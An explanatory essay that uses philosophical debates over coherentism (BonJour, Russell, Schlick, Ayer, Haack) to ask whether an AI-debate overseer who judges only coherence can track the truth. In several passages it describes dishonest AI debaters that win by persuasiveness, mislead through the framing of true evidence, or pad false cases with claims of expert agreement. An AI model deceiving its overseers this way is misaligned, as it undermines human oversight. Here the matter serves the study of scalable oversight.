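# Can an overseer who judges only internal coherence stay connected to the world?

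## What does it mean to judge by coherence alone?

Some methods for supervising advanced AI ask a judge to choose between two well-argued answers without being able to check either against the facts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) set up a small version of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judge had to answer a question about a science-fiction story without being able to read it. Two language models that had read the story argued for three rounds, one for the correct answer and one for the most tempting wrong answer, and then the judge picked between them. The judge's only link to the text was a tool that marked every quotation that matched it. Without the tool, the judge could have compared the two cases only on whether they were consistent, how much they explained, and how well they met the other side's points.

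Philosophers have long debated coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it coheres with the believer's other beliefs. A set of beliefs or statements is coherent to the degree that its members are consistent with, support and explain one another. Critics say that beliefs can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. If they are right, a judge who has only arguments to go on could likewise accept claims that fit together but have nothing to do with the world.

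### The overseer

An overseer, or judge, is the person or model that decides whether to accept an AI system's answer. The ground truth is the correct answer, which depends on the facts and not on what anyone argues. Outside input is information that depends on the facts and not on what an arguer chooses to say, such as a measurement, a test result or a verified quotation. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) formally models the overseer's difficulty. In the model, a person questions an AI system, and every statement under review is either true or false, but neither party can look up which.

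Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making limited human oversight go further, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. An overseer who is only short of time can still pick a few answers and check them properly, but one who is less capable than the system may not be able to check any. The same paper found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

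In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In many experiments, the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that asking a chatbot a hard question and then pressing it for reasons is very similar to consultancy.

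The story experiment weakened its judge by hiding a document. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls this an artificial barrier, and most of the published findings on debate come from setups like this. An overseer of a much stronger system might have every document and still fail to follow the reasoning.

### Justification and the regress of reasons

A belief is true if the world is the way the belief represents it, and justified if the believer has good grounds for it. A lucky guess is true but unjustified, and someone fooled by an expert forgery may have a justified belief that is false. Laurence BonJour, who gave coherentism one of its fullest modern defences in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), called justification "a means to truth". In a passage quoted in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*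 (Hauptli 2013), he argued that the concept of justification would hardly matter if people could simply see which of their beliefs were true. Because they can't, they need an indication of truth that they can access, and so does an overseer.

Grounds raise a problem of their own, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* has a homely example of it. Someone believes that tomorrow is Wednesday, because today is Tuesday and Wednesday follows Tuesday. But those two beliefs need grounds as well, and so do the grounds for them. James van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, sets out four claims that together force the series to go on for ever:

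- Some beliefs are justified. Sceptics deny this.
- No belief is justified unless some other belief serves as a reason for it. Foundationalists deny this.
- A belief can serve as a reason only if it is itself justified. "Positists", as van Cleve calls them, deny this and let reasons run out in things a person or society simply assumes.
- If one belief is a reason for another, the other cannot also be a reason for the first, directly or through intermediaries. Coherentists deny this.

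A few philosophers, the infinitists, accept all four claims and the endless series with them. The main contest is between foundationalists and coherentists.

Foundationalism is the view that some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs, and that the rest depend on them. The lecture notes *Theories of Justification* give the example of a person with total amnesia, cut off from perception, who feels only a tingle. The belief "I feel a tingle" looks justified, although the person has no other belief to support it. Foundationalists need not claim that such beliefs are certain. Weak foundationalists, as BonJour (1978) describes them in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, hold that basic beliefs start with slight support of their own, too slight for knowledge, and that coherence among them strengthens it.

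Coherentists do not see how a sensation can give a statement even slight support of this kind, since a sensation is not itself a statement. The American philosopher Donald Davidson concluded that only a belief can be a reason for holding another belief. Foundationalists reply that an experience can make a belief probable without itself being a belief.

### Why BonJour's version is not a circle

Denying the last of van Cleve's claims seems to permit arguing in a circle. Suppose A is the reason for B, B for C, and C for A. Anyone who doubted C at the start has no less reason to doubt it at the end. This is because, as *Theories of Justification* explains, each step shows only that if one belief is justified, then so is the next. No set of such conditionals, whether arranged in a line or a circle, establishes that any of the beliefs is justified.

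BonJour rejected the assumption that justification passes along a line, from earlier beliefs to later ones. His account, which Hauptli (2013) sets out in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, has four stages: particular beliefs are linked by inference, these links make the whole system coherent, its coherence justifies the system, and each belief is justified because it belongs to a justified system. BonJour could therefore say that the apparent circle is "not genuinely a circle", because a belief depends in the end on the system and not on another single belief that depends on it in turn. In everyday disputes, reasons still run in a line until they reach premises that everyone present accepts. People need to appeal to mutual support only when someone questions the system as a whole.

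On this view, beliefs form a web in which each draws support from several others. In van Cleve's illustration, beliefs B and C support A, while A, D, J and K support B.

Some critics think this only relocates the circularity. A system is coherent because its members support one another, so a belief still helps to support the beliefs that support it. Coherentists answer that the stones of an arch support one another in the same way, and that calling mutual support vicious without saying why assumes the point at issue. The answer seems fair as far as it goes, since nobody is offering A as the proof of A. But it depends heavily on the step from "this system is coherent" to "this system is justified", and if justification is a means to truth, that step needs a reason. The two classic objections to coherentism both attack this step. The isolation objection is that a purely internal property gives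 no reason to think the system matches the world. The alternative-systems objection is that incompatible systems can be equally coherent.

The coherence of a system also doesn't guarantee that each belief in it is justified. Erik Olsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, points out that a belief can belong to a highly coherent system and be the one member that doesn't fit. The coherence of the other beliefs shouldn't count in its favor. A judge could likewise accept a disputed claim because it appears in a long, orderly argument, even if the claim barely connects with the rest of it.

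### A theory of justification, not of truth

A coherence theory of truth is different and bolder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines it as the view that a proposition is true solely because it coheres with a particular set of propositions. BonJour did not hold this view. He thought that a belief is true when it fits the world as it is, independently of what anyone thinks, and that people can use coherence to tell, fallibly, when a belief is true.

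An obvious difficulty for the coherence theory of truth is that false statements can cohere with one another. "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces". Defenders reply that the set of statements has to be one that somebody actually believes. It is unclear how many defenders the theory has had. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view.

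Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that a coherence theory of justification leads to a coherence theory of truth. If truth were a match with objective facts, he reasoned, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match them, so coherence could not be the test of truth. Since he held that coherence is the test, he concluded that truth consists in coherence. Nicholas Rescher objected that the argument works only if the test must be infallible, and a test can be good without being infallible. An overseer needs Rescher's answer because the ground truth about the story is in the story, and a judge can weigh two cases faultlessly and still choose the wrong one. If truth were simply coherence with the judge's beliefs, that could not happen, and the question of contact with the world would not arise.

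### What coherence consists of

Consistency is not enough. "Joan is sitting", "2+2=4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday" do not contradict one another, but they don't support one another either. Philosophers have tried to say what more it takes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism compares their definitions using three statements about a suspect:

- A: John was present when the robbery happened.
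- B: John has the same type of gun as the robber.
- C: The day after the robbery, John paid a lot of money into his bank account.

A. C. Ewing's 1934 definition is the strictest. A set is coherent if it is consistent and each member follows logically from all the others taken together. The set containing "it is raining", "it is cold" and "it is raining and cold" passes. The statements about John fail, because a man can own the gun and bank the money without having been near the robbery. Hardly any set of beliefs that people hold would pass.

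C. I. Lewis, in 1946, replaced logical consequence with probability. A set is coherent (he said "congruent") if each member is more probable given all the others than it is without them. For John this means that

P(A | B and C) > P(A),

and likewise for B given A and C, and for C given A and B. The left-hand side is the probability of A on the assumption that B and C are true. Under normal circumstances all three inequalities hold, so the set is coherent.

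Lewis's definition also makes mutual support less strange. For two statements, P(A | B) > P(A) holds exactly when P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B), and the second inequality is symmetric in A and B. So if B supports A, then A supports B, without any circular reasoning. But the definition covers only the support that single members get from all the rest, not the support that pairs or larger groups might get. It also classifies sets as coherent or not without measuring how coherent they are, which later numerical measures try to do.

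The words "under normal circumstances" also matter, because a judge must already know something about the world to see that the story about John hangs together. The gun and the deposit make John's presence more likely only to someone who knows, for instance, that robbers tend to end up with money. Van Cleve draws on Bertrand Russell's idea that one fact can make another probable only against a background of laws, or at least rough generalisations, and people learn those from particular cases.

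BonJour thought that no single relation captured coherence, and gave five criteria:

1. A system is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the more probabilistically consistent it is. Believing something while also believing it to be extremely improbable counts against a system, though it is no contradiction.
3. Inferential connections between beliefs increase coherence, in proportion to their number and strength.
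4. Division into subsystems with few connections between them reduces it.
5. Unexplained anomalies reduce it.

This is closer to what a judge does with a real argument. But BonJour said little about how to weigh the criteria when one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies. Taken literally, the criterion about connections also favors bigger systems, since they have room for more connections. One repair is to divide the number of connections by the number of beliefs. This would matter for a judge, because otherwise a debater could gain coherence just by saying more.

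Even the first criterion, consistency, is hard to check. Alvin Goldman, whom Hauptli quotes, cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation that an ideally fast computer using truth tables would need twenty billion years to check 138 independent propositions for consistency. Truth tables are the crudest method, but a judge with an afternoon to read a long transcript will still rely on an impression of coherence.

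### How far the overseer resembles the believer

The overseer and the believer described by coherentism both have to decide what to accept without comparing statements with the facts. They can examine how the statements relate to one another and still accept a set that is coherent but false. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that explanations, too, can be coherent without tracking the causes of what they explain. Its evidence from two domains is enough to refute the general claim that coherence signals grounding, but it doesn't show how often coherent explanations are ungrounded.

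The resemblance is looser in other respects. The believer described in BonJour's theory examines its own beliefs, while an overseer examines what other agents have said. BonJour had to presume that the believer has a roughly correct grasp of what it believes, but the overseer can read the transcript to establish what the debaters said, even if it doubts that their statements are true. The overseer is therefore closer to Lewis's version of coherence, which concerned "supposed facts asserted". One of Lewis's main examples was a group of witnesses telling the same story, where one can ask how likely each witness was to say this if it were false.

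Witnesses can also lie. Unlike a faulty memory, a debater can choose every sentence for its effect on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* observes that a dishonest debater wins by being more convincing than the honest one. A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how the framing of truthful evidence can steer a judge's interpretation of it. But an opposing debater who looks for flaws helps the judge, and a solitary believer has no such help. Whether this help outweighs the debater's ability to mislead is an empirical question.

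Finally, the overseer has beliefs of its own. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges who saw only the question and the two answers, with no arguments, were right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. AI judges were right 48% of the time. So the people seem to have had a little to go on before anyone argued, perhaps a sense of how stories usually turn out. Such beliefs can also mislead, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats the habit of favouring what one already thinks as a challenge for scalable oversight. But because overseers have these beliefs, hardly any real overseer judges strictly by coherence alone. It also considers how well a case fits what it already knows, much of which came from the world. How much that helps depends on how much the overseer knows about the question, and people want scalable oversight mainly for questions where it knows very little.

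## What do the isolation and alternative-systems objections show?

An overseer who knows very little about a question has to go by how well each case holds together. The two classic objections to coherentism give different reasons for thinking that this is not enough. The isolation objection concerns a single system and its relation to the world:

1. Whether a system of beliefs is coherent depends only on how its members relate to one another.
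2. Those relations could be just the same if the world were different and most of the beliefs were false.
3. So the coherence of a system gives no reason, by itself, to expect its members to be true.
4. A property that justifies beliefs must give some reason to expect them to be true.
5. So coherence by itself does not justify beliefs.

The alternative-systems objection compares one system with another:

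1. For any coherent system, there is another that is equally coherent and incompatible with it.
2. If coherence alone justifies beliefs, equally coherent systems are equally justified.
3. Two incompatible systems cannot both be wholly true.
4. So someone who goes by coherence alone cannot tell which of them, if either, is true.

The third step of the isolation objection doesn't strictly follow from the second. Smoke can occur without fire but is still a reason to expect it. Likewise, coherence might usually go with truth even though it can occur without it. But we know how fires make smoke, and a coherentist has to explain why coherence would go with truth. BonJour answered that a system must take in observations and stay coherent as it does so, and Davidson answered that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. Unless some such answer works, we have no reason to treat coherence as a sign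 of truth.

The isolation and alternative-systems objections could each succeed where the other failed, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second a variation on the first. Suppose that only one fully coherent system were possible. The alternative-systems objection would fail because the system would have no rivals, but that alone would be no reason to think the system matched the world. Now suppose that every coherent set of answers to ten questions had to contain exactly nine correct ones. Coherence would be an excellent sign of truth, so the isolation objection would fail. But two coherent sets with their mistakes in different places would still disagree on two questions, and coherence could not settle either question.

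Philosophers don't all separate these objections in the same way. The University of Southampton's *Justification* uses the term "the input or isolation objection", and Selim Berker's notes for Harvard University's *Lecture 17* (2025) also limit the isolation objection to the complaint that a coherent system needs no input from outside. Berker treats the missing link to truth as a third objection, which the other two make worse. Treating it separately has some merit, since a system could take in plenty of input from a broken instrument and still be mostly false.

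### Bishop Stubbs

An early version of the alternative-systems objection is known as the "Bishop Stubbs objection", as The Philosophers' Magazine notes, after an example of Bertrand Russell's. Russell was criticizing the idealist Harold Joachim, who held that truth is the coherence of a single all-embracing whole and that any separate statement is only partly true. For Joachim, people fall into error when they take a partial truth for the complete truth. Russell (1910) argued in *Philosophical Essays* that, on this view, someone who declares with full confidence that Bishop Stubbs used to wear episcopal gaiters is in error, while a philosopher who remembers that all such truths are partial can declare that Stubbs was hanged for murder, which he wasn't, without being in error.

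A coherentist would naturally reply that the hanging clashes with known facts and so doesn't belong in the coherent whole. Russell answered that this reply relies on facts that people already count as true in the ordinary sense. If coherence were the only test, someone could add other false statements, perhaps about a victim and a trial, and the result might be as coherent as the truth, "as in a good novel".

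Joachim had also appealed to experience, saying that only one whole could amount to a complete experience. Russell found the word ambiguous. If "experience" includes picturing things, false statements enter it as easily as true ones, since a reader can picture the bishop hanging from the gallows. If it means finding out what is true, it can pick out the right system, but it then relies on a notion of truth that the coherence theory was supposed to replace.

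Russell was attacking a coherence theory of truth, and his objection is more damaging to that theory than to a coherence theory of justification. If coherence made statements true, two equally coherent but incompatible systems would both be true, which is a contradiction. A coherence theory of justification implies only that two people can justifiably believe incompatible things, which is not a contradiction.

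### Schlick against Neurath and Hempel

In the 1930s a similar problem divided the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to unify the sciences. Its members disagreed about protocol sentences, which are records of who observed what, where and when. In a paper reprinted in *Logical Positivism*, Neurath argued that these records could be rejected like any other sentence. In his account, scientists compare each new sentence with the system they already accept. If the two conflict, they can discard the sentence, as they would with "In Africa lions sing only in major scales", or change the system to fit it.

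Neurath imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With one hand Kalon records that there was nothing in the room but a table, and with the other that there was nothing but a bird. At least one report must be rejected, even though both are observation reports. Neurath also imagined a sorting machine with the accepted laws and facts built into its gears, and a bell that rings whenever someone feeds in a sentence that contradicts them. The operator must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine.

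Moritz Schlick thought this made truth a matter of mere agreement among statements. *The Foundation of Knowledge* (Schlick, 1934) argues that a fairy story would then be as true as a chemistry textbook, provided it contained no contradictions. Its author could set the story on a distant star to avoid conflict with what people already believe, but he could just as well demand that everyone else change their statements to fit his. Anyone who starts with two sets of conflicting statements can restore consistency by dropping either set. Neurath's machine has the same problem, because the bell signals that something must change but not what.

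Schlick also gave an example of isolation, in which all the books a man reads and all the teachers he hears agree perfectly with one another but conflict with much of what he observes. If the man had to side with the larger coherent body of statements, he would have to give up his own observations. Schlick said he would never do this, and would exclaim "What I see, I see!" Neurath considered it a historical accident that people hold on to their own reports more stubbornly than to other people's.

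Schlick's argument is weak in treating coherence as only the absence of contradiction. He gives a better answer to a stronger rule, which is to prefer the system that requires the fewest changes to the statements people have made. Those statements include jokes and lies, and excluding them requires asking where each statement came from, which means relying on the origin of statements instead of their agreement. His own fixed points were momentary observations such as "Here now blue". He thought these were certain, but that writing one down turned it into an ordinary, fallible report. They would be little use to an overseer, who receives almost everything in writing.

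Carl Hempel took Neurath's side and proposed that the true system is the one that scientists "of our culture circle" actually adopt. A. J. Ayer, in the same collection, objected that someone has to find out what scientists adopt, which requires an appeal to fact. Hempel had tried to avoid this by putting the claim inside the system, where the accepted reports themselves support the statement that scientists adopt exactly one set of reports. Ayer replied that any number of incompatible systems could each contain the statement that scientists accept it alone, together with the reports needed to support that statement. A debater could similarly add to a false case the claim that the experts agree with it.

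Some coherence theorists had held that only one completely coherent system is possible. Ayer saw no reason to believe them, since people always seem able to invent a rival that is just as large and just as free from contradiction. He also pointed out that, on their view, adding to a system would make it less trustworthy. If only one system were free from contradiction, any other that seemed consistent would have to contain a hidden contradiction, and a larger system has more places where one could go unnoticed.

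Ayer's essay also quotes H. H. Price's early and clear version of the isolation objection. Price argued that if judgments support each other, accepting one would make it reasonable to accept the rest, but they might all be false, however large the group. He thought that at least one judgment must have some probability that doesn't come from belonging to the group, much as weak foundationalists do. Ayer rejected this because he could make no sense of a statement being probable independently of all evidence.

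### Ten questions and 1,024 sets of answers

One could try to rule out the rival systems with a stricter definition of coherence. In *Idealism*, Ewing (1934) required each member of a coherent set to follow logically from the rest. A small example is enough to test this requirement.

If ten yes/no questions have no bearing on one another, and consistency requires only that exactly one of "yes" and "no" be true for each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent sets of answers. Only one is entirely correct. A consistent set picked at random would have five correct answers on average, which is no better than guessing. Reversing every answer in the correct set produces a set that is perfectly consistent but entirely wrong. A language model trained only to be consistent can also settle on a wrong set.

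Ten unrelated answers fail Ewing's test because none of them follows from the other nine. But suppose we add an eleventh statement to each set, saying that all ten of its answers are correct. Each answer now follows from the eleventh statement, and the eleventh follows from the ten answers. All 1,024 sets then pass, so logical tightness does not identify the true answers. The added statement contains no new information, so a coherentist could fairly ask for explanations that are harder to fake. Whether false cases can meet that higher standard as easily is a separate question.

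Each verified answer halves the number of remaining sets. If a measurement shows that the answer to the first question is yes, 512 sets remain, and after *k* checks 2¹⁰⁻ᵏ remain. But each check settles only the question it was about. After three checks, someone who chose at random among the remaining 128 sets would get the three verified answers right and, on average, half of the other seven. The checks must also be correct, because a faulty one eliminates the true set.

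The numbers change if the questions have logical links. Here Q1 stands for the first question, and so on.

| Links between the questions | Consistent sets | Left if Q1 is verified as yes | Left if Q1 is verified as no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| A yes to Q1 implies a yes to Q2 | 768 | 256 | 512 |
| A yes to any question implies a yes to the next | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| All ten have the same answer | 2 | 1 | 1 |

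Links can therefore make one verified answer much more useful. In the last row, a single check settles every question. Without that check, the judge must choose between ten yeses and ten noes, and will be either completely right or completely wrong. More generally, if logic leaves even one question open, at least two sets survive, because each possible answer belongs to a complete and consistent set. Logic alone can narrow the options to one set only where it settles every question. Schlick allowed for something like this in pure geometry, where a statement needs only to agree with the axioms.

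Links that depend on how the world works could leave only one coherent set, but the judge would need a reason to believe that those links hold. If an arguer is the only source for them, it can choose links that leave whichever set it prefers.

### Cut off from one's own experience

Later philosophers focused on the gap between a person's beliefs and their own sensory experiences. These experiences, such as seeing a certain image, are not beliefs, and a person can have them without forming any belief that describes them. Paul Moser, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A posteriori* (1998), argued that coherentism neglects the evidence these experiences provide. It makes justification depend only on relations among beliefs, so it seems to allow justified beliefs that have nothing to do with what the believer sees and hears.

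Berker's Harvard University notes illustrate this with Magic Feldman, who has exactly the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and exactly the experiences of the epistemologist Richard Feldman. When Johnson believes that he is about to pass the ball, so does Magic Feldman, who might be looking at a pile of student essays. If Johnson's beliefs are fully coherent, then so are Magic Feldman's, and coherentism implies that they are fully justified, which seems absurd.

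Price worried that a person in a flawless simulation could have beliefs that fit his experience and still be wrong about the world. Magic Feldman's beliefs, by contrast, don't fit even his own experience, although his senses give him what he would need to correct them.

A coherentist might answer that Magic Feldman is impossible, because nobody can be wrong about how things appear to them. But infallible beliefs about appearances would make an excellent foundation, so anyone who accepts them seems to have little reason to be a coherentist. It seems more promising to count experiences as part of the coherent system, alongside beliefs. Magic Feldman's system would then differ from Johnson's, which deals with the case, but the coherentist would have to give up the idea that only beliefs can support beliefs.

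An overseer can make Magic Feldman's mistake. In the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, a judge would have made it by comparing the two arguments and ignoring the marks that showed which quotations were genuine.

### Can both sides be justified?

The usual reply to the alternative-systems objection in the Harvard University notes is that rival systems can be equally justified, and that this is not a problem. One person may believe a claim while another, with a radically different but equally self-supporting system of beliefs, believes its negation. Each is justified given their other beliefs, and this "seems like exactly the right result".

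Everyday cases do support this reply. Ana's colleagues, who have never misled her, tell her that a bridge is closed. Ben's colleagues, just as trustworthy as far as he knows, tell him that it is open. Both beliefs seem justified, though one is false. But their beliefs differ because Ana and Ben received different information from outside. A fairer test of coherence would give them the same experiences and reports, and let each invent a different but equally coherent account of the bridge. It is much less obvious that both would still be justified. So the reply seems to get some of its appeal from evidence that pure coherentism doesn't count.

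The reply is also hard to reconcile with BonJour's idea that justification is a means to truth. Someone who chooses among the 1,024 sets by coherence alone has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the correct one. A coherentist can avoid this difficulty by giving up BonJour's idea and treating justification as believing responsibly. Someone fooled by an expert forgery, for instance, may still have believed responsibly. This is a defensible position for a theory of justification.

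But an overseer has to accept one answer and reject the other. Suppose one debater argues that a drug is safe, the other argues that it isn't, and their cases are equally coherent. Learning that each answer is justified relative to the case for it doesn't help the overseer choose. The overseer could prefer the case that fits better with its own beliefs, but a second overseer with different beliefs might choose the opposite answer and be equally justified. At most one would be right about the drug. A well-run clinical trial would help them because its results depend on what the drug does to patients.

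## Can a coherent system take in observations without resting on foundations?

A clinical trial can break a tie between two coherent cases only after someone believes its result, and a coherentist has to explain what justifies that belief. If the measurement justifies it directly, the belief has support that doesn't come from other beliefs, which is what foundationalists claim. In 1985, BonJour tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that the world causes observational beliefs but only other beliefs justify them. In 1997, he wrote that this account had failed.

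### A red book on a desk

BonJour began by separating how a person comes to hold a belief from what justifies it. Someone who glances at a desk and at once believes there is a red book on it has not inferred it from anything. BonJour called such beliefs cognitively spontaneous, and argued that they could still depend on other beliefs for their justification. He took the idea from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, as Hauptli (2013) explains in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Sellars compared using concepts to playing a game that people enter through perception, where a stimulus prompts a move but is not itself a move.

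The person looking at the desk could justify her belief like this:

1. My belief that a red book is on the desk is cognitively spontaneous and belongs to kind K.
2. Conditions C obtain.
3. Cognitively spontaneous beliefs of kind K, in conditions C, are very likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

Kind K might be visual beliefs about the colour of medium-sized objects, and conditions C might include normal lighting. These details matter because the argument fails for some equally spontaneous beliefs. Someone may see a car flash past and believe it was a Lotus, but that kind of belief is too specialised for the third premise to hold. Someone who sees a fat man in a hall of mirrors can't rely on the second premise.

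People don't go through this whole argument when they see a book. According to Susan Haack's *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992), BonJour didn't think they had to, but he did require the argument to be their actual reason for keeping the belief.

The premises must also be justified from within the person's system of beliefs. The third is a generalisation about human observers, so it is supported like any other scientific law. The second depends on beliefs about the room, the light and so on. The first is harder to justify, because it is true only if the person has the belief and the belief is both spontaneous and of kind K.

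BonJour suggested showing that a belief is spontaneous by looking for other beliefs from which the person could have inferred it. If there are none, the belief probably wasn't inferred. Observations also tend to be more specific than predictions. A chemist might predict a milky-white precipitate in a test tube, but she sees a particular shade of white settling in particular swirls, which she couldn't have predicted from what she already believed.

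That leaves the claim that she has the belief at all. Here BonJour relied on the Doxastic Presumption, that a person's grasp of her own system of beliefs is approximately correct. He did not try to justify it. Alvin Plantinga explains in *BonJourian Coherentism* that BonJour thought this unnecessary because his theory only worked out what follows if the presumption is true.

### From observation to truth

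The red-book argument shows how a coherentist can use observation, but someone who distrusted all her spontaneous beliefs could also have a coherent system. BonJour therefore added the Observation Requirement to answer the isolation objection. Under this requirement, none of a system's empirical beliefs are justified unless it includes laws that treat several kinds of cognitively spontaneous belief as highly reliable. Someone whose system meets the requirement can't ignore what she sees and hears. Hauptli quotes BonJour's underlying idea that observation should be able to confirm or refute, at least indirectly, any claim that isn't justified a priori (by reason alone).

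BonJour answered the alternative-systems objection by requiring a system that somebody actually holds and that stays coherent as new observations come in. A novelist can make a set of statements coherent once, but a system that somebody holds also has to take in spontaneous beliefs. These arrive whether or not they suit the system, so they can contradict it. Someone who believes that the desk is bare and then sees a book on it has to change some belief. BonJour saw no reason to expect more than one system to stay coherent in the long run. If two did, he thought, coherentism would be no worse off than many other theories. In the example of the ten yes/no questions, spontaneous beliefs would act like verified answers if they were correct.

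BonJour still had to show that a system of this kind was likely to be true. Hauptli (2013) sets out his argument in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*. If spontaneous beliefs, which nobody chose, keep entering a system, we should expect it to become incoherent or to need constant revision. When it stays coherent and stable for a long time, something must explain this. BonJour thought the best explanation was that spontaneous beliefs are generally caused by the things they are about, and that the system as a whole roughly matches reality. The argument is stronger the longer the system lasts and the more coherent it is.

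This makes a good deal of sense. Someone who has walked around a town with the same map for years and has hardly ever had to correct it has good reason to think the map is accurate, but only if she has really been walking around the town.

### Observation in name only

Haack's main objection is that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous. It might require only that people *believe* they have spontaneous beliefs and that these are generally reliable, or it might require that they *have* spontaneous beliefs, prompted by their senses.

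On the first reading, the theory is coherentist, since it refers only to beliefs and their relations. But a person could meet the requirement with no input, just as someone could imagine years of successful walks with a map. On the second reading, the requirement guarantees input, but justification depends partly on where beliefs came from, which isn't a relation among beliefs. Haack concluded that the second version is no longer coherentist. It isn't foundationalist either, because spontaneous beliefs still need support from other beliefs.

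BonJour seems to have moved from apparent input to real input without noticing. Just after introducing the requirement, he wrote that it guarantees "at least apparent input from the world". In the next chapter, where his argument for truth needs real input, he wrote that it guarantees "ongoing observational input". The only reason to think that justified beliefs are probably true is his argument from long-run coherence, which assumes that the input is real. A defender would therefore be arguing in a circle if he said that someone who is justified in believing that she makes observations probably does make them.

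The case of Magic Feldman shows how little the first reading excludes. He has the beliefs of a basketball player but the experiences of a philosopher. According to notes from Harvard University, he might also believe that he formed his beliefs spontaneously, by sight, in good viewing conditions, and that such beliefs are usually true. He would then have a complete red-book argument for the belief that he is about to pass the ball.

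The Doxastic Presumption causes a separate problem. A person can't tell whether a belief coheres with her system unless she knows what is in the system. She can't use coherence to justify her view of what is in it, because she would need to know the contents already. A foundationalist can say that people are directly aware of at least some of their own beliefs, but a coherentist can't. So BonJour left the presumption unjustified and concluded only that if a person is roughly right about what she believes, she can have good reason to think her other beliefs true. Plantinga found nothing in the book that commits BonJour to the claim that anybody's empirical beliefs are in fact justified.

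### Demons and other explanations

Even if the input is real, something other than truth might explain why a system stays coherent. Descartes imagined a demon that deceives people about everything, and such a demon could feed someone a stream of false beliefs that fit together perfectly. BonJour used probability theory to compare the two explanations. Let E be the long-run coherence of the system, T the hypothesis that the system is roughly true, and D the hypothesis that a demon is responsible. Then

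P(T | E) / P(D | E) = [P(E | T) / P(E | D)] × [P(T) / P(D)].

A sceptic can describe the demon so that E is certain. The first ratio on the right then can't favour T, as BonJour accepted, so T has to be more probable than D before anyone considers the evidence.

BonJour argued that coherent beliefs are more likely to come from a world they describe accurately than from a deceiving demon. If all we know about the demon is that it causes beliefs, we have no reason to expect coherent ones. If we add that the demon wants to produce exactly this coherent pattern, the hypothesis becomes so specific that it is very improbable from the start. BonJour saw that the same was true of his own hypothesis, since a world could cause beliefs in countless ways and very few would make the beliefs accurate. He replied that evolution explains how creatures with accurate spontaneous beliefs could come to exist,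 while nothing comparable explains the demon's wishes.

William Alston, whom Hauptli quotes, answered that inventing a similar explanation for the demon would be "child's play". We prefer the evolutionary story because we have evidence for it, but that evidence comes from observation, and the argument was supposed to show that observation can be trusted.

BonJour's argument that T is more probable than any one sceptical hypothesis also doesn't show that T is probable. Suppose that T starts with a probability of one in a million, and that 2,000 different demon hypotheses each start at one in a billion. T is a thousand times as probable as any one of them, but together they are twice as probable as T. If T and the demon hypotheses would each make E certain, and E couldn't occur under any other hypothesis, then the probability given E that the system is roughly true is only one in three.

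Ordinary human belief systems may be a more troubling case than demons. Marshall Swain pointed to the skewed beliefs of people without scientific training, and to religious systems of belief, as problems for the claim that a stable system is unlikely to be badly wrong. Incompatible religions have lasted for centuries among people who can see and hear normally. BonJour could reply that these systems are less coherent than they look, or that believers make too few observations that could upset them. The second reply is plausible, but it suggests that the number of observations matters less than whether they bear on the disputed beliefs.

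Critics also found that the theory itself rests on a foundation. BonJour couldn't use observations to show that observations are reliable, so his argument for truth had to be a priori. He held that people can see that some a priori claims must be true, with no further support. Plantinga relates this to a question from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who asked why we should trust reason more than perception when both "came out of the same shop". Plantinga partly sympathizes with BonJour, since we know the senses sometimes mislead us. But a theory that trusts rational insight directly already accepts one kind of foundation, so it needs a good reason to reject foundations in perception.

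### Why BonJour gave the theory up

In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) conceded that a carefully built coherentist theory can include "a semblance of empirical input" but can't guarantee that the input is real. He said Haack's criticism, along with many others, had helped convince him.

He also accepted that the alternative-systems objection comes back. One system may include the claim that its owner spontaneously came to believe that the book is red, and another that its owner spontaneously came to believe it is blue. Each can include laws stating that such beliefs are reliable. Any number of these systems can exist, and each meets the Observation Requirement when judged by its own claims.

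In 1985 BonJour had answered that somebody must actually hold the system, and anyone who tried to live by an invented one would soon find that the spontaneous beliefs it described weren't occurring. By 1997 he saw that to find this out, a person must be directly aware of what is going on in her own mind, and coherentists can't appeal to such awareness. They can offer her only another belief, that a particular spontaneous belief occurred. That belief must itself be justified by coherence, and the inventor of a system can include it too.

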